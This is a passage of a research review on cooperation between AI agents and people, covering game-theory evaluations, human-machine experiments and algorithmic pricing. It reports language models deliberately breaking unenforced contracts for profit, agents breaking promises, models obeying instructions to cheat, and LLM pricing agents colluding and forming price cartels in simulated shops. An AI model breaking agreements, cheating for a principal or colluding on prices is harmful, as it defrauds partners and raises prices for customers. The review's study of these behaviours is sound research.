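Without a mechanism, the recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated in about half of its decisions, and it mostly free-rode in the public goods game. Qwen and the non-reasoning version of Gemini also defected, although earlier studies had linked defection to reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that these two defected because developers now train all their models on written-out reasoning, including models that answer immediately.

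Contracts' lead comes mostly from the public goods game. One likely reason is that retaliating against a free-rider in a group of three also hurts the third player, whereas a contract penalizes only the free-rider. In the trust game, repetition did slightly better than contracts. With three runs per combination, small differences like that one may be due to chance.

The agents were fairly good at designing contracts. In the public goods game, under 94% of the proposed contracts, no player could do better than to cooperate fully, whatever the others did. One good proposal was often enough, because the agents tended to vote for it and then sign. Mediators did worse partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available.

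Contracts can also leave one player worse off while the group gains. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have had if everyone had cooperated. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

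Reputation produced the most surprising results. The fuller record contains the information players need to excuse justified defections, yet it led to less cooperation than the basic one. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all, although a reputation is supposed to reward cooperation. In additional tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when further rounds were less likely, even though this should weaken the incentive to cooperate. The models may have had trouble reading the records, which listed games within games.

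Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models gave for their decisions. Under all the mechanisms, the most common reasons were maximising the model's own payoff and playing a strategy that is stable against rational opponents. Models hardly ever mentioned social norms or a dislike of inequality. So they cooperated because the rules had made cooperation serve the objective in their prompt. Critics of the optimistic view would expect this, but it also means that people can get cooperation from agents with selfish instructions.

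### Why selection helped instead of hurting

In a one-shot dilemma, defectors earn more than cooperators against any partner, so selection normally increases their share until no cooperators are left.

The mediator reverses this. Suppose players in a large population meet at random, and a share *s* delegates while the rest defect. With the standard payoffs, delegators earn 3 points with each other and 1 with defectors, or 1 + 2*s* on average, while defectors earn 1 with everyone. Delegators therefore spread even if they start out rare. The same formula applies to the contract if players cooperate when both sign and defect otherwise.

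Under repetition, cooperation needs a larger initial share of cooperators to spread, because grim trigger does better than defection only if enough partners use it too. With an 80% chance of another round, it spreads only if more than a seventh of the population already uses it.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by starting with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increasing the shares of those that earned more. Without a mechanism, average payoffs fell from 7% to 2% of the way to full cooperation. They rose from 59% to 99% with repetition, from 70% to 100% with mediators and from 80% to almost 100% with contracts. GPT-4o's share fell without a mechanism, because others exploited it, and with mediators, because it often failed to use them. The researchers couldn't do the same calculation for reputation because partners change every round, which leaves no fixed match-ups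 to compare.

This result is encouraging if owners keep whichever agents earn most. However, the simulation changed only how common each model was, not how the models behaved. Owners in a real market would also look for new agents that could exploit the mechanism, and Tewolde and colleagues leave the effect of purpose-built agents to future research.

### Contracts that nobody enforces

In CoopEval, the software transferred the points automatically, so an agent that signed a contract couldn't break it. Many real agreements are only promises until someone enforces them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested how three newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, behave in that situation.

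In their 11-week simulation, a customer paid a caterer in odd weeks, and the caterer bought ingredients and delivered meals in even weeks. Ingredient prices could change, food could spoil, and deliveries to the caterer could fall short. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own earnings, and nothing in the simulation forced it to pay or deliver.

To separate keeping a contract from negotiating one, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts and had the models carry them out with a program as partner. The program kept to the contract for as long as the model did and stopped dealing with it after a breach. The researchers also put a copy of this program in the model's place, as a benchmark for what an honest and skilful agent could earn. These are the results for suppliers:

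| Supplier | Average profit | Games in which it broke the contract first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.9 | 41.7% |
| Compliant benchmark | 49.0 | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.7 | 16.1% |

Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than the benchmark by breaking contracts that their partners had kept. One Claude supplier delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, usually by withholding the final payment after receiving all the meals. That payment is the last move of the game, so the supplier can't respond. Some models likewise defect in the known final round of a prisoner's dilemma.

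The breaches were about as common in contracts that a careful supplier could fulfil 95% of the time as in much harder ones, so difficulty doesn't explain them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate but only 56% of the suppliers', so some of the suppliers' breaches were probably mistakes.

The models were much better at protecting themselves. When a partner never paid or delivered, they stopped paying or delivering too in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. As a supplier, Claude was the slowest to react and lost about 20 units before it stopped, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

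When Sajja and colleagues told the models in the prompt not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. Suppliers given both messages earned substantially less than the benchmark. Much of their earlier profit had come from cheating, and without it they were less skilful than a simple honest program.

CoopEval's result for contracts therefore applies only when players reliably lose more than they gain by breaking the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma contract, if a defector has to pay only with probability *e*, exploiting a cooperator earns on average 5 points minus *e* times the payment, so the payment must be more than 2/*e* points to deter it. The payment must exceed 4 points if the victim can collect half the time, and 20 points if the victim can collect one time in ten, which is more than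 either player could earn in several rounds.

### Contracts in code and in words

Even an enforced contract may fail if its wording leaves gaps. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) compared contracts written as code with contracts in ordinary language. They used six models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and paired each with a copy of itself.

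Two players cross a small board of red and blue squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour, and since one player has the red chips and the other the blue, they often need each other's help. They can make non-binding promises to supply the chips for each other's later steps. On average, the models failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

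On boards where neither AI player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract. When the players could agree beforehand on which squares to pay for and software carried out the agreement, both finished in 79% of games. When the agreement was in ordinary language and another AI model judged each turn whether it covered the move, both finished in 46% of games, less often than with no contract.

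The judge was accurate, and the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. The difference came from later trading, which players still needed because most contracts covered only part of the route. Players with a contract in words proposed fewer than half as many further deals, and when they turned down a trade, they usually said that the contract already provided for them. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each board, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

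Contracts also work only if agents are willing to sign them. On boards where only one player could finish alone, contracts written in code raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's, so a self-interested stronger player would have had little reason to sign.

### Comparison with people

People also cooperate more when they can build a reputation, but apparently less than when they deal with the same partner repeatedly. In 2004, the economists Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels compared experimental markets in which strangers traded without feedback, strangers could see feedback on each other, or the same people kept trading. Feedback substantially improved trade, but repeated dealing worked better. The models in CoopEval also cooperated more when they could build a reputation, and more again when they played the same partner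 repeatedly.

For a different comparison, Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment suggesting that people give more when help passes between changing partners than when it goes back and forth between the same two. But people in that experiment received help and then helped someone else, whereas the models had to judge a partner by its record.

Like the models, people rely on simple records. Tewolde and colleagues cite another 2001 experiment in which people seemed to judge others by their actions, without considering whether a defection was justified. People can also manage without an official record. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which they acted on gossip, even when it was unreliable, and reports that gossip can also sustain cooperation among self-interested language models. If so, CoopEval's poor results for reputation may be due more to the format of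 the records than to a general inability of the models to use them.

The nearest human comparison for contracts is an experiment that James Andreoni and Hal Varian published in 1999. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma, each player could make a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. Cooperation increased but remained far from universal, even though selfish, rational players would always have cooperated. The models in CoopEval came closer to full cooperation under contracts, but the two experiments' rules and payoffs differed too much to show that models use contracts better than people do.

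Human groups also enforce cooperation through costly punishment, which depends on someone being angry enough to punish at their own expense. A contract can deter defection among agents that feel no anger. It also wastes less, because the defector's payment goes to the victim, while punishment leaves both the punisher and the defector poorer.

### Who enforces the rules

The mediators in CoopEval had no interests of their own. The experimenters' software followed the winning rule exactly, and the agents had no reason to doubt it. In a real market, the mediator might be a trading platform that earns fees from one side, or a company whose own agents are among the players. If a dishonest mediator cooperated for Ben and defected for Anna after both had delegated, she would get 5 points and he would get 0. Agents that delegate therefore have to trust the mediator instead of their partner. This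 can still be an improvement, since one mediator is easier to audit than thousands of unfamiliar agents.

Publishing the mediator's code would help only if users could check that the operator runs that code. Users would also have to accept the mediator's rule for trades in which only one side delegates. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, a 2026 marketplace simulation, tells its agents that cancelling such trades prevents exploitation but may discourage people from using the mediator.

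Language models could do some of this work, but they may be too lenient. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that current models tend to be "overly forgiving" when they judge reputations, and can be unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run. The judge in Wyse and colleagues' experiment was accurate, but it only had to decide whether an agreement covered a particular square on a board.

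When nobody can enforce a contract, the parties must rely on repetition and reputation. Both work only if others can recognise an agent later. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can create and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may not have a stable reputation to protect. An owner could retire an agent with a bad record and start again under a new name.

One remedy is to make the owner liable for what the agent does, and another is to require a deposit. If Anna and Ben each hand over 3 points before they play, the victim of a defection can be sure of collecting. But someone has to hold the deposits and decide whether a breach occurred. Software can easily do both when the agreement concerns moves in a game or payments between accounts. In a catering contract, a person would have to check that the food arrived and was fit to eat.

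## Experiments with people and machines together

Most of the agents described so far played against other agents. Many will also have to deal with people, who may treat a machine differently from a human partner. If people take advantage of cooperative machines, owners will have a reason to deploy less cooperative ones, so people's behaviour matters as much as the machines'.

### S#, a program that kept its promises

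Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, tried to build a program that could cooperate with both people and other programs. They first compared 25 existing algorithms in repeated two-player games with two choices each. Strategies such as generous tit for tat did well in the prisoner's dilemma but not across the whole range of games. A learning algorithm called S++ performed best overall. Copies of S++ soon cooperated with each other, but pairs of S++ and a person cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds in four games. People also failed to cooperate consistently with one another.

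The researchers then gave S++ the ability to talk, and called the result S# (pronounced "S sharp"). S# has a set of ready-made strategies, or "experts". Some follow a plan for sharing the gains and punish a partner who departs from it, some follow such a plan without punishing, and one simply limits the damage that a hostile partner can do. S# chooses among them like this:

1. Estimate the most that each expert could earn per round.
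2. Drop any expert whose estimate is below the "aspiration level", which is the average payoff the algorithm currently treats as achievable.
3. Among those left, keep the experts that fit the partner's latest proposal. If none fits, ignore the proposal.
4. Pick one expert, send messages that describe its plan, and follow it for several rounds.
5. Move the aspiration level towards the average payoff from those rounds, then return to step 1.

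If the old aspiration level is *A* and the recent average payoff is *R*, the new level is *wA* + (1 − *w*)*R*, where *w* is between 0 and 1. Suppose *w* is 0.8 and the level starts at 4 in a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. An expert that aims for mutual cooperation can earn only 3, so S# rules it out and tries to exploit its partner. If the partner retaliates and both end up with 1 point a round, the level falls to 3.4 and then to 2.92, which is below 3, so mutual cooperation becomes acceptable.

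In Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, S++ began by bullying a copy of itself and switched to fair strategies when bullying failed. It also continued to exploit weaker algorithms that let it, so its cooperation came from a search for good payoffs and not from concern for its partner.

In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In some conditions, players could choose messages from a fixed list before each round. These messages were "cheap talk", meaning that they didn't affect the payoffs and players didn't have to do what they said. Being able to send messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the S# algorithm. Pairs of S# cooperated more often than either, and even without messages they cooperated about as often as people who could send them.

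Crandall and colleagues trace much of this difference to two human habits. Many people abandoned cooperation after it was well established, which almost always lowered their own earnings, and a sizable share broke some of their promises. S# rarely did either. Its selection rule tended to keep it cooperating once cooperation was working, and its promises described what its chosen expert was about to do. The researchers estimated that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, human pairs would have cooperated almost as often as pairs of S#. This estimate assumes that the players would otherwise have behaved the same, which is doubtful because people respond to how their partners behave.

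This is good evidence that a program can be more consistent than people in the same games. But S# did best with copies of itself, and according to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, it often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them. The volunteers also couldn't see whether their partner was a person or a program.

### The machine penalty

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 experiment in which cooperation collapsed as soon as people knew they were playing with a machine. Researchers call this tendency to cooperate less with machines than with people the machine penalty.

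One possible explanation is that people expect machines to be selfish and protect themselves. Another is that people expect machines to cooperate and take advantage of them. Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments to separate the two. They recruited people through an American online labour market, told them whether their partner was a person or an AI, and paid them 2 cents a point in most of the games. The AI copied human behaviour, cooperating as often as people had in the same role. Each participant played one game once, with these cooperation rates:

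| Game and role | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

The trust game gives the clearest result. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or pass the decision to the second player, who could then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. People playing first trusted the AI as much as they trusted a person. People playing second knew that their partner had already cooperated, so they faced no risk, but most still took the 100 points and left the AI with nothing.

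Predictions in the other games also count against the first explanation. In Chicken, 70% of people expected the AI to cooperate and 67% expected a person to. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain the results either. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator finishes ahead of the partner but earns less than they would have by cooperating. Few people did this, and the rate did not differ significantly between human and AI partners.

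Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which one player could do the other a favour at some risk and with no prospect of extra points. Of the players who received the favour from a person, 43% returned it, compared with 22% of those who received it from an AI. Those who didn't return it felt much less guilty if their partner was an AI.

Robert Frank's account of guilt suggests why this matters. The second player in the trust game gains 30 points by betraying the first. Someone whose guilt would outweigh that gain will cooperate with a person, but will betray a program if doing so causes no guilt. An agent without feelings may lack some of the protection that people's guilt gives to other people. The optimistic view covers how a machine behaves without emotions but omits this effect on its partner. However, people reported their guilt after they had chosen, so the experiments don't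 prove that its absence caused the exploitation.

These people also may not have done anything wrong. In most of the experiments, nobody received the AI's points, and a program has no use for money. Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this in their replications by telling half the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. People still exploited it in the trust game. But the penalty might shrink if the AI's earnings went to a particular person, who would be a less remote victim than an institution.

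### The gap between countries

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the American participants from the earlier work. The instructions differed only in language and currency.

| | Japan: person / AI | United States: person / AI |
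|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 66% / 56% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% / 42% | 49% / 36% |

The Japanese participants didn't cooperate significantly less with the AI than with people in either game. Those who exploited the AI felt guiltier than Americans who did the same, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7. The Japanese participants felt similarly about exploiting an AI and exploiting a person.

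The data can't support the abstract's claim that exploitation of AI is "absent in Japan". With the two games combined, 69% of the relevant Japanese participants cooperated with people and 61% with the AI. By the researchers' own calculation, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size. An experiment published in 2019 by Celso de Melo and Kazunori Terada had found a bias against machines in both countries.

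There is better evidence that the penalty was *smaller* in Japan. The difference between the countries was statistically significant in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may be more inclined to think of machines as having feelings, but they treat this as speculation. Whatever the reason, the American results don't show how people in general treat machines.

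### Fair agents and obliging agents

S# could send only fixed messages, but language models can hold a conversation. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time. Before choosing, each player sent two messages. Some students played with other students, and the rest with agents running on GPT-4.

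The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help its human partner, and the selfish agent pursued only its own interest. The fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on its own. The prompts did not specify which move to make or whether to keep an agreement.

Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other students. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and even less with selfish agents, by about a full standard deviation. The main results were the same in a second setting, where students knew only that their partner might be a machine.

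The cooperative agents always kept their agreements but did not get the most cooperation. Many students agreed to cooperate with them and then defected. The fair agents reached agreements more often than pairs of students did, but they sometimes broke them. Human annotators who read the agents' reasoning attributed most of these breaches to caution about being exploited or a dislike of unequal outcomes.

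Wang and colleagues argue that people respond well to conditional cooperation. Students who played with fair agents expected more of the other students to cooperate than any other group did, including the human groups. Those expectations predicted students' own choices better than anything else in the survey. Among students who played with cooperative agents, some expected other students to return the agents' cooperation and some expected them to exploit it.

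Human cooperation was highest when agents broke a few promises, but this doesn't mean designers should make agents break promises. The researchers assigned students to personas, not to rates of promise-breaking. The fair agents also sent different messages and reached more agreements, and either difference could explain their success. Nobody tested an agent that kept every promise it made but declined to make one to a partner it had reason to distrust.

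### Conversation in repeated games

Elif Akata and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which their *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* had found poor at coordination. In games with people, GPT-4 scored higher and coordinated better when it was asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The instruction did not change its goal or temperament, so the improvement seems to have come from paying attention to the partner.

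By 2026, newer models could combine this kind of play with free conversation. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people at two British universities play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas between March and June. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Most of the participants played with GPT-5.2 and knew that their partner was an AI. These are the shares of rounds in which the people cooperated:

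| Partner and conversation | People's cooperation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |

In a fourth group, people chatted with each other before every round and cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who chatted with GPT-5.2. So there was no sign of a machine penalty once the partners could talk. The apparent preference for the AI is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant by the last three games, and the human pairs played in a different laboratory with 40 seconds to chat instead of 120. The experiment also had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether people would have treated a silent human better than a silent AI.

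GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games, with or without chat, and mostly played like tit for tat. When cooperation broke down in games without chat, the person had defected first 99.6% of the time. But the model was less forgiving than people. Without chat, it almost always retaliated, and it often kept retaliating until the game ended. Akata and colleagues had likewise found GPT-4 unforgiving after a single defection.

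Exploiting such a partner earns less than cooperating with it. Each player earned 30 points a round when both cooperated and 17 when both defected, while a player who defected on a cooperator earned 37. Games lasted five rounds on average, so steady cooperation earned about 150 points. Someone who always defected against a partner that never cooperated again after a defection would earn about 105 on average, from 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four. Yet Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of the people who couldn't chat followed a strategy of always defecting, compared with almost nobody after chat.

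These repeated games differ from the one-shot games of Karpus and colleagues, where people gained by exploiting the machine. Here, people who defected mostly hurt themselves, and one conversation was enough to prevent defection. GPT-5.2 usually said it would cooperate for as long as the other player did, and then kept its word. It could therefore get people to cooperate as much as they did with other people, without breaking promises as the fair agents had, although it had the advantage of being able to retaliate.

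People nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. Their most common strategy seemed to be tit for tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI, each at about 40%. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies differ only after someone has defected, and with an AI partner that could chat, fewer than one round in six came after a defection.

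### Machines that display emotion

Designers can make a machine show emotions it does not have. Celso de Melo and colleagues (2014) had people play social dilemmas with computer characters whose faces changed after each round. The same smile had opposite effects depending on what had just happened. People reacted worse to it when it came from a competitive partner than from a cooperative one, presumably because it suggested that the partner was pleased to have exploited them.

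A written statement of how the character judged the outcome had the same effect on people's decisions as the facial expression it replaced. This suggests that people treat a display of emotion as information about what the other player wants and is likely to do next. In 2020, de Melo and Terada reported that emotional displays could strengthen or weaken the effect of a generous strategy, but made no difference when the machine played an extortionate one.

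Wang and colleagues cite other experiments in which emotional expressions or human-like faces on machines hardly changed how people played. The difference in results may depend on whether the display helps people predict the machine's next move, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

S# has no emotions, but it sent more messages of hate and threat than people did, while people sent more praise. Participants still rated its messages as no less useful than those of human partners, and many couldn't tell that it was a program. A program can send an angry message to warn a partner that defection has consequences, without the impaired judgement that anger seems to cause in people.

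A machine without emotion can therefore still give the signals that help people cooperate with it. But unlike the blushes in Frank's account, a machine's signals are easy to fake. A designer can add a remorseful face to an agent that will defect again in the next round, and people who meet enough of these agents will learn to ignore the face. Merely knowing that the display comes from a machine may weaken its effect. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2024 study in which responses that made people feel heard lost part of their effect once people knew that an AI had written them.

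### People who delegate to machines

People can also choose an agent's behaviour in advance and let it play for them. Two sets of experiments on this seem to have produced opposite results.

Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) used the collective-risk game in which Huynh and colleagues later tested language models. Some participants chose their own contributions each round, while others chose an artificial agent to play for them and could not intervene once the game started. The agents followed simple rules, such as always giving a fixed amount or adjusting to what the group had given. Groups that used agents cooperated more and reached the target more often, but the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people.

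Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied cheating. Participants reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report, about 75% were honest. When they only set a dial between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were.

The tasks differ in who loses from a selfish choice. In the collective-risk game, a selfish choice may cause the group to miss the target, and the person who made it then risks losing everything too. The die-rolling task involved no group or shared risk, and a liar gained exactly what the experimenter lost, so honesty there isn't cooperation in the strict sense. People who cheat an experimenter out of a small sum might still contribute to a pool that protects their own savings.

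The experiments also differed in how people set the goal. Choosing an agent that always gives nothing is an open decision to free-ride, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets people benefit from lying without telling the machine to lie, and perhaps without quite admitting to themselves that they want it to. But vagueness can't be the only cause, because people were also less honest when they gave the machine explicit rules than when they reported the die rolls themselves.

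Delegation also commits people to a plan. A player who has handed over ten rounds of decisions can't stop contributing out of annoyance at someone else's low contribution, or give in to the temptation to keep the last payment. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the groups' success. It resembles the optimists' argument about emotion, except that the players still have emotions and the agent only prevents them from acting on those emotions during the game. The same commitment would be harmful if the player had chosen a selfish agent.

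De Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch (2019) also found evidence that deciding in advance can help people cooperate. People in their experiment programmed self-driving cars to act more cooperatively than they did when driving themselves. Programming seemed to make the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people thought more about the common good.

Köbis and colleagues also compared how language models and human agents responded to instructions to cheat on someone else's behalf. The models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions for the particular task reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Many of the human agents refused, so a more obedient machine spares a person who wants to cheat from having to find a willing human assistant.

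## Observation of deployed systems: who benefits when machines cooperate

Agents can cooperate well with one another and harm people outside the group. The best-studied example is price collusion, in which competing sellers keep their prices above the level that competition would produce. Each seller gives up the customers it could win by cutting its price, and the other sellers gain from its restraint. The sellers are cooperating in the ordinary sense, but their customers pay higher prices as a result.

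The simulated market in a study by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, shows how much customers can lose. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. If each firm sets the best price it can, given the other's price, both charge $1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.92. With 100 potential customers, the firms earn these profits in dollars (Anna's first):

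| | Ben charges $1.92 | Ben charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna charges $1.92** | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| **Anna charges $1.47** | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and charging $1.92 is the cooperative move. But when both firms cooperate, 21 of the 100 customers stop buying and the rest pay 31% more. If a customer's gain is the most they would pay minus the price, customers lose about $1.70 for every dollar the firms gain.

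### Pricing programs that learned to retaliate

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a program that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from reward. The program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices both firms charged last time. It works like this:

1. Look up last period's prices.
2. Usually choose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes pick one at random, less and less often as time passes.
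3. Observe the profit and revise the estimate for that choice to (1 − α) × the old estimate + α × (the profit + 0.95 × the best estimate for the next period).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the program learns. The last term in step 3 makes the program account for retaliation. A price cut may raise today's profit, but if it leads to a period of low prices, the program's estimate for the cut will fall.

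The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. On average, the programs' profits ended up between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to what a single owner would earn. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the figure was 85%, or about $32 per firm in the example above.

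High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices would raise their profits. Calvano and colleagues tested for this. In about half the sessions, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy, and on average the programs earned only 0.2% less than they would have with the best possible reply. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they could not respond to a price cut, prices stayed close to the competitive level. When they reduced the weight on the next period's profit from 95% to 35%, the gain from collusion fell from over 80% to 16%.

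The programs had learned to answer a price cut with lower prices for a limited time and then return gradually to the old level, which is more forgiving than grim trigger. Like the agents in Gathering, they learned to hurt a rival without feeling any anger.

The experiment's main weakness is that the programs took a long time to settle down, 850,000 periods on average at a middling setting. A firm that changed its price every minute would need about 590 days, and one that changed it daily would need more than 2,300 years. Prices began to rise much earlier, and the programs still colluded substantially in markets with three or four firms. But few real markets would stay stable for long enough, so the simulation is a proof of principle.

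### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that adopted it, so the researchers looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

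Simply comparing stations with and without the software could mislead. If a station adopted it because a nearby competitor had just closed, for example, its margins would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, since a national decision is less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

Adopting the software raised margins (the difference between a station's selling price and its costs), but only at stations with local competitors. A 2020 working-paper version, listed under Assad, put the increase at 9%. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. With a 28% rise, a station that had been making 8 cents a litre would make a little over 10.

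This pattern is hard to explain by better pricing alone. If the software only helped managers find the most profitable price, stations without competitors should have gained too. The need for both stations to adopt the software also fits collusion.

But the study measured margins, not the rules inside the software. Calvano and colleagues mention another way prices can rise, sometimes called "collusion by mistake". A program that ignores competitors can underestimate how readily customers will go elsewhere, and therefore charge too much. If two neighbouring stations both made this error, their margins could rise without either punishing price cuts. Two of the petrol study's researchers, Clark and Ershov, drew a cautious conclusion. They wrote in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), an article for competition lawyers and economists, that adoption "may have softened competition".

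The petrol study is still the strongest evidence that pricing software can hurt customers outside the laboratory, because real drivers paid the higher prices. But it dates from before language models set prices, so it can't show what they would do.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a simulated market like Calvano's and let them set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion, retaliation, or that the competitor was also a machine.

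The researchers tested two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. The first told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second told it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Average prices ended up above the competitive level under both prompts, and were much higher under the first. Firms using the first prompt made almost as much as a single owner would have. In some runs they charged even more than a single owner would, which hurts sellers as well as customers.

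The agents tended to cut their prices after a competitor did, and to raise them after a competitor's price rise. To test whether the agents avoided price cuts because they expected a price war, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to various early periods and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than an agent's own explanation, because the researchers changed the text and observed the effect.

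It is less clear how much of the collusion is explained by the agents' concern about price wars. Of about 88,000 sentences in their original plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, although nearly all of those were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues call the concern a contributing factor, which seems right. It also has the opposite effect to the "fear" that leads a calm player to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, because expecting losses keeps these agents cooperating. Customers would be better off if the agents were less cautious.

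The main experiment dates from December 2023 and January 2024, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's tit-for-tat habits made it a good partner for people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, but would also make it a good member of a cartel, a group of sellers that agree to keep prices up.

These results come from a simulation, but several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, according to Fish and colleagues. They also cite a 2026 study in which firms that adopted AI pricing later raised their markups faster. Neither fact shows that any firm's software colludes, since better pricing could also raise markups.

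A regulator would struggle to prevent this kind of collusion by checking prompts, because neither prompt asked for anything improper. Competition law also typically targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues point out, and these agents communicated only through their prices. However, firms can't necessarily blame the software. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

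### Cartels in simulated shops

When agents can send messages, some make explicit agreements. Much of the recent evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's simulation, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

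Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, organised a price cartel there with rival shops run by other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, as Inc. reported. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's safety document for the model, lists price collusion and deception among the model's problems. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also formed cartels, and that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often.

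The trend then reversed. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude. But when Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the arena, it was the only model to start a price agreement.

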